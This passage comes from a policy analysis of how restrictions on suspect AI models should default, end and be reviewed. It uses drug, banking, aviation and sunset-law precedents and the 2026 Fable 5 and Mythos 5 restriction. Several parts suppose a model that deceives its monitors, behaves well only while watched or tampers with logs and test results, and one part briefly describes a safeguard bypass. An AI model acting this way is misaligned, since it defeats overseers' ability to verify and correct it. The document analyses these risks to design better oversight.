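With c = $2 million, C = $10 million and q = 0.3, finishing costs an expected $3 million a day, so the company saves $1 million a day by stalling. Its choice changes with the default rule:

| If the deadline passes, the restriction... | Daily cost of not finishing | Expected daily cost of finishing | Cheaper choice |
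|---|---|---|---|
| Stays | $2 million | $3 million | Stall |
| Ends | $0 | $3 million | Stall |
| Becomes a full shutdown | $10 million | $3 million | Finish |

Under the first rule, the company stalls if q is greater than c/C, which is 20% in this example. A company that is fairly sure its model is safe, with q at 10%, would rather finish the investigation, because that costs it only $1 million a day. So the rule fails on the companies with the most to hide, which are the ones that most need it. An outsider who roughly knows the two costs could treat an unexplained delay as evidence against the model.

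Lighter restrictions give a company more reason to stall. If the restriction cost only $1 million a day, stalling would be profitable at any q above 10%. Companies tend to choose light restrictions when they have little evidence, so those are the cases they have the least reason to finish investigating.

Ending the restriction at the deadline rewards stalling even more, and the company with q at 10% might now stall too. Suppose it could finish a 30-day investigation on day 10. Stalling for the other 20 days would cost it $40 million, and then the restriction would end. Finishing would cost it an expected $1 million for each day it hoped to sell the model, so stalling would be cheaper if it hoped to sell the model for more than 40 days.

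A default of full shutdown reverses the incentive. Finishing now saves the company (1 − q)C, or $7 million a day. Because it saves something at any q below 1, the regulator doesn't need to know q for this to work.

This default creates two new problems, though. One is that the investigators may clear the model too hastily. Suppose it is the last day and half the tests are still to run. Declaring the model safe, instead of admitting that the investigation isn't finished, would save the company $2 million a day if the default were to leave the restriction in place, but $10 million a day if the default were a shutdown. The investigators will therefore be under much more pressure to find nothing wrong, which is a strong reason to have someone outside the company judge the verdict.

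The company may also avoid opening a case. If an honest investigation has a 20% chance of missing its deadline, the expected cost after that date is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 3 = $4.4 million a day. Under the rule that leaves the restriction in place, the company could have stalled for $2 million a day. Because the stricter default more than doubles the expected cost of admitting to a suspicion, it should come with a countdown that the company can't avoid by not opening a case.

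A regulator could choose something between these extremes. The restriction after a missed deadline only has to cost the company more than qC to make finishing worthwhile. In the example, a tighter restriction costing $4 million a day would be enough. But the company usually knows more about q than the regulator does, and if q were really 60%, the restriction would have to cost more than $6 million a day. The regulator could therefore tighten the restriction in steps, perhaps weekly, ending in full shutdown. This gives honest investigators some extra time, and a stalling company will eventually prefer to finish.

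Among other simplifications, a shutdown in this model lasts for as long as the company would otherwise have sold the AI model, but most shutdowns would probably end after a repair. If the repair takes 60 days, the expected cost of finishing the investigation is 0.3 × $10 million × 60 = $180 million. Stalling costs $2 million a day, so it would take 90 days to cost more than that. The company would then stall only if it planned to replace the AI model within about three months, which is quite plausible because AI companies often replace their leading models within months.

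The inequality also leaves out the harm that a dangerous model might do under a light restriction, the lawsuits that could follow, and the employees who would object to the delay. These could easily outweigh a saving of $1 million a day, so some companies may not follow the financial incentive that the inequality describes.

### When the product is already on sale

US drug regulation has a close match for the first row of the table. Since 1992 the FDA has granted accelerated approval to some drugs for serious diseases based on early evidence, such as a shrinking tumor, provided that the company later runs a confirmatory trial to show that patients actually benefit. The company can sell the drug in the meantime, so c is close to zero. A good trial result would add little to sales, while a bad one could end them.

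In 2022 the inspector general of the US health department reported that 104 applications with accelerated approval still had unfinished confirmatory trials, and that 35 of these had at least one trial past its original completion date. Some companies may have stalled, but early approval also makes the trials harder to complete. Patients have less reason to join a trial, where they might receive a placebo, if their doctor can already prescribe the drug.

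Congress changed the rules in December 2022. The FDA can now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it approves the drug. Companies must report their progress about every six months, and the agency has a faster procedure for withdrawing approval. These changes make it harder for companies to start trials late or hide delays. But if the deadline passes, the drug still stays on sale until the agency decides to act.

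An AI regulator could reasonably be less patient. A confirmatory trial may take years because the disease progresses slowly, while most tests of an AI model take days or weeks. Withdrawing a cancer drug may leave patients with no other treatment, but customers of a suspect model can often switch to an older version or a competitor. A drug also remains the same compound throughout its trial, whereas an AI company may update its model during the investigation. The investigators would then have to show that their earlier results still apply.

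### When the company wants the restriction lifted

Clinical holds leave the restriction in place by default, but they give companies much less reason to stall. The trial can resume only with the agency's permission, however long the company takes. If every trial under an application has been on hold for a year or more, the regulation reproduced by FindLaw lets the agency move the application to inactive status.

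A drug company, by contrast, has nothing to sell until its drug wins approval. Delay under a complete hold costs it about as much as a permanent ban (c ≈ C), and it can end that loss only by finishing the investigation. A partial hold is less severe, but a company that treats a few enrolled patients still isn't earning the profits it hopes for.

A restricted AI model usually still earns money, because the company may lose some customers or features but keeps the rest of its business. An AI regulator that copied the clinical hold, including its default, would therefore give companies a much weaker incentive than the FDA does. Models are also harder to study than drugs because, unlike a toxic compound, a model might behave better when researchers are watching.

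The restriction on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 came closer to a clinical hold than the government may have intended. Anthropic could comply only by withdrawing both models from everyone, so the restriction cost it as much as a full withdrawal. This gave the company a strong incentive to finish the repair, and it regained full access in 19 days without any published deadline. But Perez notes that the government never published the order and disclosed no specific national-security finding. Outsiders haven't seen a list of requirements that they could check the repair against.

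The 30-day limits in clinical holds transfer well because they bind the agency rather than the company. Without such a limit, an official who fears blame for lifting a restriction can leave a complete and satisfactory answer unread. The FDA also lets only division directors impose, keep or lift a hold, and they can't delegate that power, so the company knows whose decision it is waiting for. An AI regulator could easily adopt both rules. If it missed its own deadline, the case could go to a more senior official. Shutting the model down would make little sense, since the company would have done its part.

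### What automatic deadlines achieved in banking

Before 1991, American bank regulators had wide discretion over troubled banks and preferred to work with them informally. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (1991), a review by Congress's auditors, sampled 72 cases of banks struggling to meet minimum capital standards. In about half, the regulators' efforts neither raised the bank's capital nor corrected the underlying cause.

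Prompt corrective action replaced some of that discretion with a series of steps. A bank that becomes undercapitalized generally has 45 days to submit a plan for restoring its capital. The regulator then has about 60 days to decide, and it may accept the plan only if the plan rests on realistic assumptions and is likely to work. By default, a bank that doesn't submit an acceptable plan in time faces the stricter measures meant for "significantly undercapitalized" banks, even if its capital hasn't fallen that far.

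The system had a serious test after 2007, and it did get banks closed sooner. One quarter before failure, the typical failed bank had equity worth 1.76% of its assets, compared with minus 1.03% for those that failed between 1980 and 1994. It is much less clear that earlier closure also reduced losses, as Congress had hoped. The Offices of Inspector General put losses at about 25% of the failed banks' assets, up from 21% in the earlier period, though FDIC officials cautioned that the newer figure was an early estimate made during a severe crisis.

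GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) offers a more direct comparison. Of 569 banks that went through the process from 2006 to September 2010, 270 failed, all at a loss to the insurance fund. The median loss was 27.7% of assets, compared with 29.1% for the 25 banks that failed without going through the process first. After adjusting for the banks' finances, GAO estimated that the process reduced losses by one to three percentage points, but the difference was not statistically significant. With only 25 banks in the comparison group, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. It also couldn't count banks that had stayed healthy to avoid the process, and FDIC officials told GAO that banks often held extra capital for that reason.

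The countdown to the deadline mostly started too late, because capital tends to fall only after a bank's loans have gone bad, and banks report their own figures. In reviews of 108 failed banks that had gone through the process, the inspectors general found 20 that dropped straight from adequate capital or better to the lowest category, skipping the categories between. Outside valuers later valued failed banks' assets at a median of 36% below book value. A company that reports its own AI test results could delay the start of a countdown in the same way, even without lying.

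Regulators often knew about the trouble before the capital figures showed it. More than 80% of the failed banks had been on a watch list, on average for over a year. The law allowed regulators to move a bank to a stricter category early because of unsafe practices, but only one of the four agencies used that power, and only twice. One reason was that the procedure required notice and a hearing, and other enforcement orders were often quicker. Still, GAO found that in many cases regulators took no enforcement action, or acted only days before the bank failed or entered the automatic process.

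In 2011, GAO recommended that bank regulators consider triggers based on something other than capital. The regulators considered the idea but never adopted it, GAO complained in an April 2023 statement quoted in ABA Banking Journal (2023). Signature Bank had failed that spring, one day after the FDIC substantially downgraded it. GAO later reported that new FDIC guidance would have made examiners consider escalating their concerns about Signature as early as 2019, but would not have required them to escalate. FDIC officials said they planned to make this a requirement.

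The automatic part of the system therefore worked much more reliably than the optional part. Regulators told GAO that the 90-day limit also gave the FDIC time to prepare a sale and attract higher bids. They said it helped state officials close banks despite heavy pressure to wait. An AI company could similarly use the time before a shutdown date to help customers move their work to another model.

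But the 90-day clock for banks starts from a capital ratio, so the regulator has little to investigate before acting. Investigators of an AI model have to find out what is wrong before anyone can decide what to do, because no single ratio shows how dangerous the model is. The FDIC also protects depositors when a bank closes, while nobody guarantees service to a model's customers.

The banks in these reviews also differ from the leading AI companies in size. Most were small, and some officials told GAO that large banks were more likely to receive financial help or extra time. Only a few companies make the strongest AI models, so an automatic shutdown would usually affect the equivalent of a very large bank. Legislators who wrote such a rule might well undo it once it started to cause harm.

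### Matching the default to the suspected cause

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) argues that a model that malfunctions needs a different response from one that works against the people who run it. For malfunctions, the paper recommends circuit breakers, which are automatic cut-offs that people can reset quickly. Stock exchanges use them to halt trading when prices fall too fast. For a model that resists control, the paper recommends measures that officials impose deliberately, increase in stages and keep until they have verified that the danger is gone.

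If two groups of AI agents are flooding each other with requests, cutting the connection stops the problem, and engineers can restore it after fixing the bug. But a model that has been deceiving its monitors may behave well under restriction and start again afterwards. Lifting the restriction early would bring back the original risk, and the model might have learned more about how its overseers respond.

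For a suspected malfunction, a short restriction that ends by default may be acceptable, especially if the fault would be easy to detect if it returned. If the company suspects deception, the restriction should never end just because a date has passed. Gruetzemacher argues that a circuit breaker must fail safe, leaving the system disconnected if the breaker is compromised. The same principle suggests that the company should treat the deadline as missed if the model could have altered the logs or test results that the investigation relied on.

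The paper addresses catastrophes in which regaining control of an AI system would be extremely costly, so applying it to everyday restrictions goes well beyond its intended use. It proposes a framework but doesn't test it. It mostly omits how to verify that a system is safe, which is usually the hardest part of investigating a suspect model.

A measure kept "until verification" leaves the restriction in place after a missed deadline, so a company that controls the investigation gains by never completing the verification if c is less than qC. The restriction should therefore not loosen without verification, and it should tighten if verification is late.

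Investigators often won't know at first whether they are dealing with a malfunction or deception. They could start with the stricter default and switch to a quick reset once they show that the cause was accidental. If that takes two days and the restriction costs $2 million a day, a harmless bug costs the company an extra $4 million. But starting with the quick reset could release a deceptive model before anyone knows what it was doing.

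## Setting an end date and the conditions for return to normal use

When an investigation finishes, somebody still has to end the restriction by restoring users' access or the model's permissions, and that person may have strong reasons to act too soon or not at all. Whoever designs the restriction can limit that person's discretion by writing down at the start how the restriction will end.

### Three ways to end a restriction

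| How the restriction ends | Who has to prove their case | What tends to go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| On a date | Whoever wants to keep it | The model returns although nobody has shown that it is safe |
| When the company meets return conditions | Whoever wants to lift it | The restriction continues although the model is safe |
| On a date, unless someone renews it and publishes reasons | Whoever wants to keep it, at every renewal | Officials renew it out of habit |

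Suppose a company cuts a suspect coding model off from the internet until June 30. With a bare expiry date, one with no conditions attached, access returns on July 1 whatever the investigators have found. People who want access restored only have to wait, so anyone who objects must make the case for a new restriction. This can work well when the restriction allows time for a job of known length, such as warning software makers about flaws the model has discovered. Anthropic announced a rule like this in November 2026, when it said it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

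Return conditions put the burden of proof on the company. For example, the coding model stays offline until the company shows that a repair has stopped it from planting flaws. But a restriction could then last indefinitely, because the company may prefer to live with a light one, or the official who has to approve the repair may keep asking for more tests. Some conditions, such as showing that a model "poses no risk", are impossible to meet.

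With the third design, the burden depends on what the published reasons must contain. If an official can renew the restriction by writing that danger "cannot be ruled out", it could last forever. If each renewal requires fresh evidence of danger, the design is little better than a bare expiry date, because a stalled investigation produces no evidence and the restriction would lapse. A sensible middle course is to require the official to name the unmet return conditions, describe what the investigators have done since the last renewal, and give a date for the next test.

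### Why a bare expiry date can release an unsafe model

A restriction can reach its end date before anyone has tested the model. Suppose a restriction lasts 30 days, and there is a 20% chance that the restricted model is dangerous and a 30% chance that the investigators won't finish in time. If they do finish, they identify a dangerous model 60% of the time and never flag a safe one as dangerous.

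If nobody acts on the findings, an expiry date alone returns a dangerous model to normal use with a probability of 20%. Adding an escalation trigger that fires on a bad test result lowers the probability to 0.2 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4) = 11.6%, because a dangerous model then returns only if the investigators run out of time or miss the problem. If the trigger also fires when the tests are unfinished, a dangerous model returns only after a completed test misses the problem, and the probability falls to 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.4 = 5.6%.

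The stricter trigger creates a 24% chance (0.8 × 0.3) that the model is safe but stays restricted after day 30 because the tests are late. That delay seems acceptable if the tests need only another week or two. The remaining 5.6% comes from weak tests, and no rule about dates can remove it.

An escalation trigger has to cancel the expiry date as well as tighten the restriction. Otherwise, under a 30-day restriction, the company could find a serious problem on day 29, move the model to a stricter level, and return it to normal use the next day. Once the trigger has fired, the restriction should end only when the company meets the return conditions.

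The trigger should also stay active for a while after the model returns to normal use. An outside researcher, or customers' wider use of the model, may produce new evidence the day after a 30-day restriction ends. If the trigger has ended too, whoever receives the evidence has to start a new case, probably against a company that has just told its customers the matter is closed.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

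There were conditions of a sort for lifting the US government's June 2026 restriction on two Anthropic models, but nobody published them and they seem to have changed over time. Anthropic had released both models on June 9, the filtered Fable 5 to the public and the less restricted Mythos 5 only to a few partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and others spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards before launch. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

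The dispute began when Amazon researchers reported a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Administration officials said that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model, as reported in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. But Anthropic said the method mostly consisted of asking the model to read code and fix its flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the model identified several vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Eight other models, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, also succeeded when Anthropic gave them the same exploit task.

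If Anthropic's tests were sound, the bypass gave attackers little that they couldn't get elsewhere. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result.

On Friday, June 12, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) quotes an Anthropic source as saying that at 1 p.m. the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" but giving no further details. The formal directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. and required a license before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model. Anthropic cut off everyone to comply, and users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

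Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter cited a risk that military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia would get hold of the models. The directive's legal basis was doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely does not count as exporting it, and that Congress was still considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access. One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive.

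### What Anthropic had to show

The formal route back to normal use was to apply for a license, but in practice Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day and the apparent requirements kept changing. On June 12 an administration official said the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, perhaps within weeks, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026). Anthropic had no way to meet that condition itself. Within days, an official was describing talks about fixing the vulnerabilities in Fable 5, which only Anthropic could do.

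Lutnick gave a third account on June 26, when he allowed a partial return of Mythos 5. His letter, described in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), said the department had evaluated "diversion risks", appropriate safeguards were in place, and Anthropic had committed to work with the government on future releases. The letter didn't explain how the company had answered the original concern. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that officials worried about Mythos reaching partners too closely linked to China, which may have been a separate concern.

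The June 26 decision covered more than 100 American companies and agencies, along with the foreign employees of those organizations and of Anthropic. Fable 5 stayed offline, and foreign customers had no return date for either model. Mythos 5 came back first despite having fewer safeguards. The danger of a model depends on its users as well as its abilities, and the government could choose the users of Mythos 5 from a list. Staging the return by user is a good way to restore the most valuable work early, and defenders of critical infrastructure probably had the strongest claim to early access.

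On June 30 the department withdrew all the controls, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Lutnick, who had signed both earlier letters, announced the decision, so the same official imposed the restriction, judged the evidence and lifted it. He had reserved the right to change the list of approved users "at any time". Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that it was not immediately clear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials.

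The best public evidence is about Anthropic's new filter, which blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. Testers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examined the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. This is reassuring about Fable 5 but makes the decisions harder to explain, because if the old safeguards were already that strong, their weakness can't be the whole reason for the withdrawal. The 99% figure also applies only to one known technique, and Anthropic gave no figure for variations on it.

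The repair, a new filter, blocks legitimate users' harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, and passes them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. A return condition that counts only successful attacks encourages this, since a company can always meet it by blocking more. The government could also have limited how many harmless requests the filter may refuse.

### What each side said about the process

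An administration official told Fox Business that Anthropic's "recklessness" had led to the controls, and others said the company had dismissed their concerns. A source close to Anthropic replied that the company had received no details in the first call and had never refused to fix anything. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes a Politico interview in which a White House official called the controls a "last resort" after hours of pleading.

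Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but said the process should be set out in law, transparent, fair and based on technical facts. It warned that withdrawing models over narrow bypasses would stop nearly all new releases, because every developer's safeguards have such bypasses. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restriction. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* objected that the decision was not based on formal testing or an agreed threshold, which made it hard to tell a safety measure from an attack on a company the administration disliked.

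A Commerce spokesman reasonably defended the department's speed. It reached a decision on the vetted users in two weeks and on everyone else in 18 days, much faster than for most of the restrictions described below. Perez is also fairly positive about the ending, describing it as sequenced and conditioned on evidence. It was sequenced, but "conditioned on evidence" seems generous, because nobody outside the talks knew what evidence would be enough.

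Unwritten conditions also let an official ask for unrelated things. By the end of June, Anthropic had promised the government early access to future models, a large allocation of computing power for testing and research, and teams to work on shared priorities. These commitments had little to do with whether Fable 5 was safe to use that month, though they may be good ideas, and Anthropic says that some of them continued earlier work. A company will agree to a lot to get its product back, especially when it is preparing to sell shares to the public, as Anthropic was. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) notes that open hostility with the administration could have stood in the way of the sale.

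Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for bypasses. It would score how much a bypass adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it enables, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily other people could find it. One condition for returning to normal use could be that no known bypass scores above a certain level.

### Groundings of aircraft

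Aviation regulators also lift restrictions when a condition is met, but they put the condition in writing. As Perez recounts, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the Boeing 787 in January 2013 after two incidents involving lithium-ion batteries. The planes could fly again once operators had modified the battery system by an approved method. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX in March 2019 and lifted the order 20 months later. By then it had listed the corrective actions that each aircraft needed "before further flight", and the return also involved changes to software and pilot training. Neither grounding order set a date for the fleet's return.

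Neither return depended on the accident investigators finishing their work. The 787s were flying again by the spring of 2013, but American investigators didn't publish their final report on the first battery fire until late 2014. Boeing's redesign included a sealed steel box that would contain a fire and vent the smoke outside, so it protected the aircraft even if nobody knew exactly what had started the fire.

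An AI company might return a model to use before fully understanding a fault if it has a safeguard that works whatever the cause, such as requiring human approval before a coding agent publishes software. The case for doing this is much weaker if the company suspects deception, because the model might look for a way around the safeguard.

Having no end date did little harm in these cases, partly because grounded aircraft, like drugs under a complete clinical hold, earn nothing. Boeing and the airlines therefore had a strong incentive to meet the conditions. The FAA could also inspect each modified aircraft against a fixed list. An AI regulator that used the FAA's approach would need an equally definite list. It would also need a deadline, because most restricted models still earn money.

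### The pause on gain-of-function research

A restriction can last a long time if lifting it requires a new policy instead of a repair. In October 2014 the US government stopped funding certain gain-of-function studies, experiments that could make the viruses behind influenza, SARS and MERS more dangerous or easier to spread among mammals. The pause was to last until the government had completed a review and adopted a policy on such research, which took more than three years, until December 2017.

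The affected scientists could do little to end the pause. Improving a laboratory's safety equipment in 2015 would not have ended it, because there was no condition for laboratories to meet. Officials could end the pause by finishing the policy, but they lost much less from the delay. The first condition reported for Fable 5 had the same flaw, since Anthropic, the affected company, could not strengthen the government's own security.

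The pause also became narrower before the policy was ready. According to Francis Collins, then director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), it covered 21 projects, and the agency exempted 10 of them. Some of the exempted work may have been urgent or harmless, but the agency released almost half the projects through individual exceptions rather than under a general policy.

The delay did produce a new policy, which replaced the broad pause with case-by-case review. A panel of officials had to weigh the risks and benefits of each proposed experiment of this kind before the government would fund it. A regulator might reasonably do the same with a whole class of AI models. But a company with one suspect model needs a condition it can meet by its own efforts, and officials writing a general policy need their own deadline.

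### The drilling moratorium of 2010

After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010, the US Department of the Interior imposed a six-month moratorium on deepwater drilling. The end date turned out to matter less than the politics and paperwork around it.

In June a federal judge blocked the order. The judge called it a "blanket moratorium, with no parameters", as Perez reports, and criticized the department for assuming that every deepwater rig was as dangerous as the one that had exploded. The department withdrew the order and issued a second one with the same effect. The judge ruled that this was contempt of court, but an appeals court disagreed, because the injunction had covered only the first order.

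The department lifted the second order in October 2010, several weeks early. But companies still needed permits under tougher safety rules, and the department didn't approve the first new well of the banned type until the end of February 2011. Perez cites an estimate that deepwater permits fell by about 71%, and notes that some rigs left the Gulf and two drilling companies later went bankrupt.

An AI regulator could get around an expiry date in the same way, by letting one restriction end and issuing a nearly identical one the next morning. The rules should therefore count a new restriction as a renewal, which needs published reasons, if it is based on the same suspicion. They should also define the end of a restriction as the day customers regain access, since a company whose restriction has formally ended could still wait months for an approval.

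The judge's complaint is relevant too. The June 2026 directive covered both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, although the reported bypass concerned only Fable's safeguards. Officials may have had a good reason to include both, since the two models have the same abilities. If they had given a written reason for each model, it would have been clear whether they did, and the directive would probably have been easier to defend in court.

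### How often officials simply renew

The third design depends on lawmakers reviewing the restriction seriously at each renewal, and legislatures have a mixed record of doing so. Case studies of sunset clauses show that laws are easily renewed without serious review, but since most of the research consists of such studies, there is no reliable figure for how often this happens.

The best-known American example is the Patriot Act, which Congress passed weeks after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Sixteen of its surveillance provisions were due to expire at the end of 2005. Congress held many hearings and then, in March 2006, made 14 of them permanent and gave the other two a new date. It kept extending those two, and in February 2010 the Senate approved another year by voice vote without debate. Congress made major changes only in 2015, after Edward Snowden revealed that the government was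 using one of the two provisions to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. Both provisions lapsed in March 2020, when Congress couldn't agree on the terms of another renewal.

The expiry dates gave critics regular chances to reopen the question. But major reform required new information from outside, and the provisions ended in a political deadlock, without any finding that the country no longer needed them. Similarly, the UK Parliament passed a 1974 law against terrorism in days as a temporary measure, then renewed or replaced it for more than 25 years.

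Legislatures sometimes let temporary powers expire. Canada gave two of its 2001 counterterrorism powers a five-year limit, and in 2007 its House of Commons voted 159 to 124 against renewing them. The limit led to a real debate and an open vote, which is about as much as an expiry date can achieve. Parliament restored the powers in 2013.

Reviews also take time and money. Between 1976 and 1981, 36 American states passed laws to close government agencies on a set date unless the legislature renewed them. By 1990, when the political scientist Richard Kearney surveyed the results in *Public Administration Review*, a dozen states had repealed or suspended these laws. Many legislatures had found that the reviews took a lot of work and closed few important agencies.

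An AI regulator should find this easier in one respect, because it would have only a few restrictions to review at a time. It is harder in another, because an official renewing a restriction on a model depends on tests that someone has to run, while a legislator renewing a surveillance law can read what the law permits. If nobody has run the tests, the official has nothing new to consider and will probably renew the restriction. It is reasonable to hope that officials who must publish their reasons will be embarrassed to copy last month's explanation, but this is unproven.

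Each renewal could be harder to obtain than the last. The official who imposed the restriction might renew it once for 30 days. After that, a more senior official would have to approve any extension, and a third renewal could also require new test results. These requirements could end a justified restriction too early if the problem is unusually hard to study, so the restriction should stay in place while an escalation trigger is active.

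### What existing AI rules say about resuming

None of the forty instruments in Perez's survey, which range from national laws to technical standards and company policies, fully specifies when a stopped system may resume. Seven have binding requirements to stop: the EU's AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, Vietnam's AI law, and two instruments each from China and South Korea. Only three of the seven provide for stopping a system while it is running. The others require measures such as suspending a service or canceling a customer's license.

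Even the more developed laws cover stopping a system in much more detail than restarting it. The EU's Act requires an organization using a high-risk system to suspend it if there is reason to think it is dangerous, but Perez finds that the Act doesn't specify the conditions for switching it back on. Perez considers Vietnam's law the most complete of the national laws on who is responsible for a stop. It allows the authorities to order a reassessment as well as a suspension, which at least implies that someone should examine the system again.

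"None" is partly a result of Perez's strict standard, since some instruments contain parts of a procedure, such as OpenAI's condition for resuming halted development. The survey also leaves out laws for particular industries, such as vehicle codes, some of which may have better rules. Still, a regulator who restricts a general-purpose model today would find no complete procedure to copy.

The June directive could have set an end date and conditions for return in a few sentences. Commerce might have written that Fable 5 would return to general use once CAISI's testers had spent 200 hours trying new bypasses without obtaining a working attack that weaker models couldn't produce. Vetted American defenders could have kept access to Mythos 5 in the meantime. The directive would have expired on July 12 unless the department published the condition that remained unmet. If a more serious bypass was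 found within 60 days of the return, the restriction would have come back.

Some of this would have to stay secret, because a full description of an unmet condition might teach attackers the bypass. The department could publish a summary and give the details to an external reviewer.

The regulator would also need some freedom to change the conditions, since investigators often discover problems that nobody thought to test for. But a regulator that can add conditions at will can keep a model restricted indefinitely. A reasonable compromise would let the regulator add a condition only if it concerns the original suspicion and comes with a published explanation. An unrelated worry, such as a foreign partner's links to China, would need its own restriction with its own evidence and expiry date.

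## Having outsiders review the restricted model

Triggers, deadlines and return conditions work only if someone reports the test results accurately. That person usually works for the developer, which may lose money if the results are bad. An external reviewer, either a person or an organization, can check the model or the developer's case for it before the restriction changes.

### What there is to check

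A restricted developer benefits from announcing that a trigger was not met, that the investigation found nothing wrong, or that the investigators need more time. The reviewer needs different evidence for each claim.

Under the trigger described earlier, testers try to get a coding model's help with 100 hacking tasks, and the restriction tightens if they succeed with more than two. If the developer reports exactly two successes, the reviewer should check the 98 failures closely, because reclassifying one as a success would tighten the restriction. The reviewer also needs the testers' logs to check whether they worked the promised 40 hours, and ideally some time with the model to try other attacks.

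A clean result deserves the most suspicion when the developer reports it just before the deadline, because missing the deadline may mean a full shutdown. Suppose the developer ran 300 coding tasks and reports that the model planted no flaws. A reviewer who can check 20 tasks a day could re-examine a random 60 of them in three days. If the developer had overlooked flaws in 15 of the 300 tasks, the sample would include at least one of those 15 about 97% of the time. If it had overlooked flaws in only three, the chance would be about 49%. Checking a sample is therefore much better at catching careless work than rare flaws, and it doesn't help if the model recognized the tests and behaved well throughout.

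A request for more time is easier to judge. The reviewer can compare the investigators' plan with the work they did, and can interview them without their managers present. If they tested the model on only six of the past 30 days, the problem's difficulty probably didn't cause the delay.

### Who chooses and pays the reviewer

A developer can get a lenient review just by picking a reviewer known for leniency. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has fairly strict rules against this. Anthropic selects the reviewers of its risk reports, but its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve them. The reviewing organization, the people doing the review and their superiors may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and their superiors also may not have family ties to anyone at the company, be romantically involved with them or live with them. The policy warns against teams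 whose revenue and reputation depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies, but it has no rule about who pays for the review.

Some reviewers avoid the problem by working for free. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says that METR, a nonprofit that tests leading AI models, accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although developers give it access and free use of their models. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has similar terms for its work at OpenAI. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* adds that OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Such screening is reasonable for people who will see company secrets, but a developer could also use it to keep out a harsh critic.

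Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, also has an agreement with OpenAI. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares Goodfire's role to contract work. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and OpenAI had reportedly considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. Goodfire may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it would be a poor choice to judge whether OpenAI had met a trigger.

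A regulator could instead collect a fee from every large developer and assign reviewers from an approved list, so that no reviewer's income depended on pleasing a particular developer. Without such a system, a developer should at least name its reviewer before any suspicion arises, because once a restriction is in force it knows which answer it wants and could choose a reviewer likely to give it.

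### Access, time and the right to publish

Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it had started giving METR "employee-like access". Six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators.

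OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, a pilot with METR, Transluce, Goodfire and Apollo Research, an organization that studies whether models secretly work against their developers. In September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outsiders employee-level access. The pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), and Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

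| | Review under Anthropic's policy | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses | Anthropic, with the Trust's approval | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves individual staff |
| Access | The risk report, with only legally necessary redactions | Offices, internal tools, internal data, interviews | A handful of models, including at least one unreleased; their raw reasoning; selected tests and records |
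| Time | 30 days to comment | About 11 weeks for the assessment published in November | Six weeks |
| Publication | Free, except for confidential information | No veto, but Anthropic can redact non-public information | OpenAI can request redactions; no results on internal-only models |

A reviewer who sees only the risk report can find gaps in the argument but can't discover a test that the report omits. Testing the finished model isn't enough either. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the problem behind the July break-in at Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. The company's procedures can also be unsafe. For example, its monitoring software may not cover every copy of the model. A reviewer of a restricted model therefore needs access to both the model and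 the records of how the restriction is working.

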